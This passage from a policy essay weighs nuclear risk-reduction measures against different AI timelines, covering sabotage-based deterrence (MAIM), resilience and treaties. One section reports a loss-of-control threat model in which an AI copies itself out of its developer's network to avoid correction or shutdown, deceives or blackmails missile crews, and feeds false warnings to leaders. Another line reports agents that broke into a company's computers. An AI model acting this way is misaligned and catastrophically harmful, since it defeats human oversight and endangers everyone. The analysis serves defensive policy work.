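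Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also wrote for the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, worries that governments would have too little time to settle such fears. American and Soviet officials had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and set up talks between their armed forces, while the balance in AI could shift within weeks or months. Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely even if a leader's prospects improve, because nobody could test it and few goals would justify the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

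If Fearon is right about where the danger lies, some of the measures would reduce risk more in the five years before the advantage than the fast case suggests. In the worked example, a measure that takes one year to set up lowers risk by 0.25 percentage points in the fast case. If fear triples the yearly risk during those five years, the same measure lowers it by 0.75 points, close to the 0.88 in the middle case at today's risk. The gain would be smaller if most of the extra risk came from planned attacks, because giving up launch under attack or setting safety switches would do little against those.

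### Deterrence by sabotage and its critics

The best-known plan for these years, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on the threat of sabotage for stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to cripple the project, first through covert interference and, if necessary, by destroying its data centres. That expectation would deter states from trying.

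Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such attacks are feasible because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, security at AI companies is poor, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. They want governments to agree on escalation ladders, clarify which activities would provoke sabotage, and let each other verify what their AI projects are doing. The clearest red line they name is AI recursively improving itself.

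In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state, because stopping its project to avoid sabotage would set it back roughly as much as the sabotage itself. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat helps even if a determined state carries on, because protecting the project would take money and time, and refusing inspections after repeated warnings would reveal the state's intentions.

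Michael Mazarr goes further in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes a first strike part of the system. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and misreading them could start a war.

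The risk of attacking on a false report is easy to underestimate. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of starting a recursion in any year. Spies would spot a real one 90 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about a third of their reports would be right, so about two in three attacks based on them would hit a project that had not started a recursion. Inspections would improve these odds, but they need the kind of cooperation that has been hardest to get.

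David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months or years, and that governments could set earlier red lines if it proves faster. They also argue, with some justification, that most of the objections are about racing towards superintelligence and would apply without MAIM. They accept that a nuclear-armed state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. This is the most serious problem for nuclear risk, because Russia has the largest arsenal and MAIM would offer it little unless its sabotage worked.

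Mazarr proposes a Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up with each other's progress, and above all make their societies and AI industries harder to damage. The promise would be about as believable as a no-first-use pledge, which rivals rarely trust, but the other measures don't depend on trust. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives either side an absolute advantage. If he is wrong, watching and waiting could be a serious mistake.

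Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reach a similar conclusion for RAND, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare counters to military uses of AI that rivals may develop, whatever course the race takes. This resembles giving up launch under attack, because a country that can absorb an attack, or a period of falling behind, has less reason to act on the first bad report. Resilience is expensive, however, and Mueller acknowledges that an attacker can look for unprotected points.

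For a government that wants to lower nuclear risk, making nuclear forces more resilient is a better bet than threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects, the strategy known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hidden submarines, decoys and well-protected command links reduce a state's fear of domination whether or not its AI industry keeps up. Threats of sabotage add another reason to go to war with a nuclear power. The case for MAIM gets stronger only if AI that improves itself can produce a weapon that resilient forces cannot withstand.

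### The measures after one state has won

A state with a decisive advantage might still leave its rivals' nuclear weapons in place. Winter-Levy points out in Rodriguez's interview that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Disarming a country by force is easier than governing it afterwards. Nuclear weapons, and the risk of accidents with them, could therefore outlast the balance of power they were built for.

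| Measure | For the leading state | For rivals it could disarm |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up launch under attack | Costs it nothing, and still prevents an attack on a rival because of a false alarm | Moot for deterrence, since launching early would no longer ensure unacceptable damage |
| De-alerting | Still guards against accidents and unauthorised launch | Still guards against accidents, and no longer weakens a deterrent that has already failed |
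| No first use or sole purpose | Mostly moot, since it could coerce others without nuclear weapons and nobody could punish a broken promise | Mostly moot, except for limited use against a neighbour or an ally of the leader |
| Hotlines | Useful for stating terms and preventing a desperate launch | Useful for the same reasons, though it has little to bargain with |
| Warhead reductions | Safe to make, but no rival could hold it to them | Moot as a bargain between equals, since the leader could demand them |

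Promises and treaties lose the most value, because they work by giving each side something the other can take away. If the United States led in AI, the old objection to an American no-first-use pledge would also disappear, because the country could defend Japan and South Korea without nuclear weapons. The pledge would then be easy to make, but it would no longer affect rivals' decisions.

Nuclear reductions agreed before one country gained an advantage from AI would still matter if a desperate rival managed to launch some of its weapons, because it would have fewer to launch. But an agreement that took as long as New START would probably come too late, and a government that feared being disarmed would refuse it.

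The leader's victory would not change the danger between two smaller nuclear powers until the leader took their weapons or policed their disputes. India and Pakistan could still misread a missile launch, and storing warheads apart from missiles would still prevent some accidents. All five measures would keep most of their value between such states. If the leader forcibly disarmed everyone, the measures would no longer matter for the disarmed states, and the risk would come from the disarmament itself, since a government that expected to lose its weapons might use some.

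### An AI system that acts against its operators

The winner of the race might not be a state. Brundage describes a loss of control in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. A system might copy itself out of the company's network so that nobody could interfere with its aims. Hendrycks and Khoja think the risk is highest during a recursion, when AI designs its own successors with very little human oversight. They think even allies of the country responsible would have reason to worry.

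A no-first-use pledge would not restrain such a system, because the pledge binds only the government that made it. A treaty limit on warheads would not restrain it either, although with fewer warheads deployed it could do less damage. Safety switches and separate warhead storage would still work, because people have to be physically present to undo them. These barriers suit the systems Brundage expects first, which could do almost any task on a computer. Brundage leaves open how soon robots could do physical work.

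The barriers to putting missiles back on alert are weaker against an AI that can manipulate people. If, as Blair assumes, there are two maintenance teams for every ten silo missiles, an AI would have to deceive, bribe or blackmail two teams to get ten missiles back on alert, or persuade a leader to order the work. That is much harder than sending a signal, but not impossible.

Keeping command systems off outside networks, known as air-gapping, would also help. Fearon suggests combining this with strong encryption and code tables kept only on paper at each end. Brundage thinks rivals share an interest in this, since each would generally prefer the other's nuclear forces to be secure.

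The dead hand would be the worst possible design in this variant, because an AI could start a nuclear war just by cutting the link carrying the officials' signal, without breaking a code or deceiving anyone. Launch under attack is also vulnerable, since an AI could feed false warning data to a president.

Hotlines matter because the victim of an attack by a rogue AI may blame the country the attack came from. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a cyberattack that a rogue AI agent might have caused. Participants stressed the need to work out quickly who was responsible, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agent had spread widely. A hotline message would help only if the AI had not also compromised the line.

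None of this would save humanity from an AI with many other means of attack. Fearon thinks AI's most worrying effects may include putting biological and chemical weapons within reach of individuals and small groups, and a hostile AI could presumably use the same knowledge. He is not sure nuclear weapons would be "even a top-five problem" if AI could brainwash the people who control them. Physical barriers are still worth having because they are cheap and remove one route to catastrophe.

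### If AI changes little for decades

If AI progresses slowly, small yearly risks add up. At the experts' rate of 0.25 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe over 42 years is about 10 per cent. At the superforecasters' rate, about a fifth of that, it is about 2 per cent.

The US Navy is building Columbia-class submarines to replace its current missile submarines and plans to keep each one in service for 42 years. A boat that started patrols in the early 2030s would still be at sea in the 2070s. The US Air Force also plans to keep its new silo missile, the Sentinel, in service until about 2075. Decisions about how many missiles to buy and how many warheads each should carry will therefore shape the risk for several decades. It would be sensible to design the new silos so that inspectors could monitor their safety switches remotely, because adding this later would probably cost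 more.

Slow AI progress changes which measures do best. The table compares three measures that each cut a yearly risk of 0.25 per cent by 20 per cent, whereas the worked example assumed a 25 per cent cut. The second measure depends on a president's decision, and each new presidential term carries a one in five chance that the government drops it permanently.

| Measure | Points saved in 15 years (middle case) | Points saved in 42 years (slow case) |
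|---|---|---|
| Takes one year to set up and lasts | 0.70 | 2.05 |
| Takes one year to set up, but a president can drop it | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Takes nine years to set up and lasts | 0.30 | 1.65 |

Over 15 years, a treaty that takes nine years to put in place is worth much less than a presidential order, but over 42 years it is worth nearly twice as much. With decades left to benefit, long lead times matter less and ease of withdrawal matters more. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of treaties, because New START was in force for only 15 years and a successor would probably need renewal too. Dismantling warheads under inspection is harder to reverse than a treaty or an order, so it is most valuable if AI progress is slow.

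If AI progressed slowly, some precautions against it would lose their justification. Governments that had refused to cut launchers because AI might find them would be keeping weapons they did not need. Any extra submarines or missiles they bought as insurance would last for decades and give rivals a reason to build more. Netting, decoys and exercises with submarine trackers are better insurance because a state can stop paying for them. Red lines against recursive self-improvement would be useless if it never happened. If a state had made exceptions to its no-first-use pledge because of AI-guided conventional attacks, those exceptions would weaken the pledge for little reason.

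A channel only for AI incidents would also be less valuable if AI progress slowed, but it would still be useful because incidents could continue even if the technology stopped improving today. AI agents have already broken into a company's computers without their developer intending it. Running the channel through the existing risk reduction centres would keep its staff practised even when AI incidents were rare. The US-China channel could not rely on these centres, because they link only Washington and Moscow.

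Slow progress could also be dangerous. In her chapter of the collection, political scientist Sarah Kreps estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that systems with some of its properties will arrive sooner. She thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure of each other. She argues that a quicker and more open transition would leave less room for miscalculation.

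Her argument is strongest if governments can see one another's progress, and she assumes they can to a moderate degree. A secret race would be both fast and hard for other governments to observe. Her 15 to 30 years could also resemble a long version of the middle case more than the slow case, with leaders continuing to fear a breakthrough that doesn't arrive. The measures would then prevent the most harm, because they would have decades to work while the risk was higher.

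### Whether short timelines make nuclear work pointless

Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years might conclude that nuclear risk reduction is a waste of effort and that people who could work on AI should do that instead. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, unless governments or companies make a serious effort to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that alone controlled superintelligence could obliterate its rivals. On this view, if both claims are right, a treaty that takes nine years will never limit anything, and the nuclear balance it was meant to stabilise will soon be gone.

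Goldstein and Salib give the strongest reply, arguing that whether AGI breaks deterrence matters more than who builds it first. They call deterrence in the age of AGI one of the most consequential questions for strategic planning over the next two to five years. If deterrence survives very fast AI progress, nuclear weapons remain the main limit on what whoever builds AGI first can do, and keeping those weapons from going off by mistake matters as much as before. If deterrence fails, the years before it does could be the most dangerous since 1945. Fearon adds that shorter timelines could bring more panicked responses.

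The worked example shows how much depends on the second point. Suppose someone gives the fast case a probability of 90 per cent, the middle case 7 and the slow case 3. If the yearly risk stays at today's level in every case, the one-year measure saves about 0.34 points, a third of what it saved with probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 per cent. The seven-year measure saves about 0.08 points, roughly a ninth of what it saved before. But if the yearly risk triples in the years before a decisive advantage, the one-year measure saves about 0.8 points even with these probabilities, while the seven-year measure saves no more than it did without the tripling.

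Short timelines are a good reason not to start a long treaty negotiation for its own sake, but they give little reason to skip measures that take weeks or months. Someone who is certain that nuclear risk will stay low until superintelligence arrives, and that superintelligence will then make nuclear weapons irrelevant, can ignore most of the list, but few people have grounds for being certain of both.

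The choice between nuclear work and AI work is harder. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next five years is 10 per cent, and a given effort could remove a quarter of the risk that remains after the first year. That would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, which is two to three times the reduction from the one-year nuclear measure at triple today's nuclear risk, and about eight times the reduction at today's risk. On those assumptions, a young researcher who could do either should probably choose AI. But the 10 per cent is only an illustration, and there is no reason to expect the same effort to remove an equal share of both risks.

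The comparison is also of little use to the people best placed to act on nuclear risk. A missile commander or a diplomat who handles launch notifications can't easily become an AI safety researcher, and a president can both order safety switches set and regulate AI companies. Specialists in both fields could work on the question that Fearon and Hendrycks disagree about, for instance by helping a government test its submarines against its own AI-equipped trackers.
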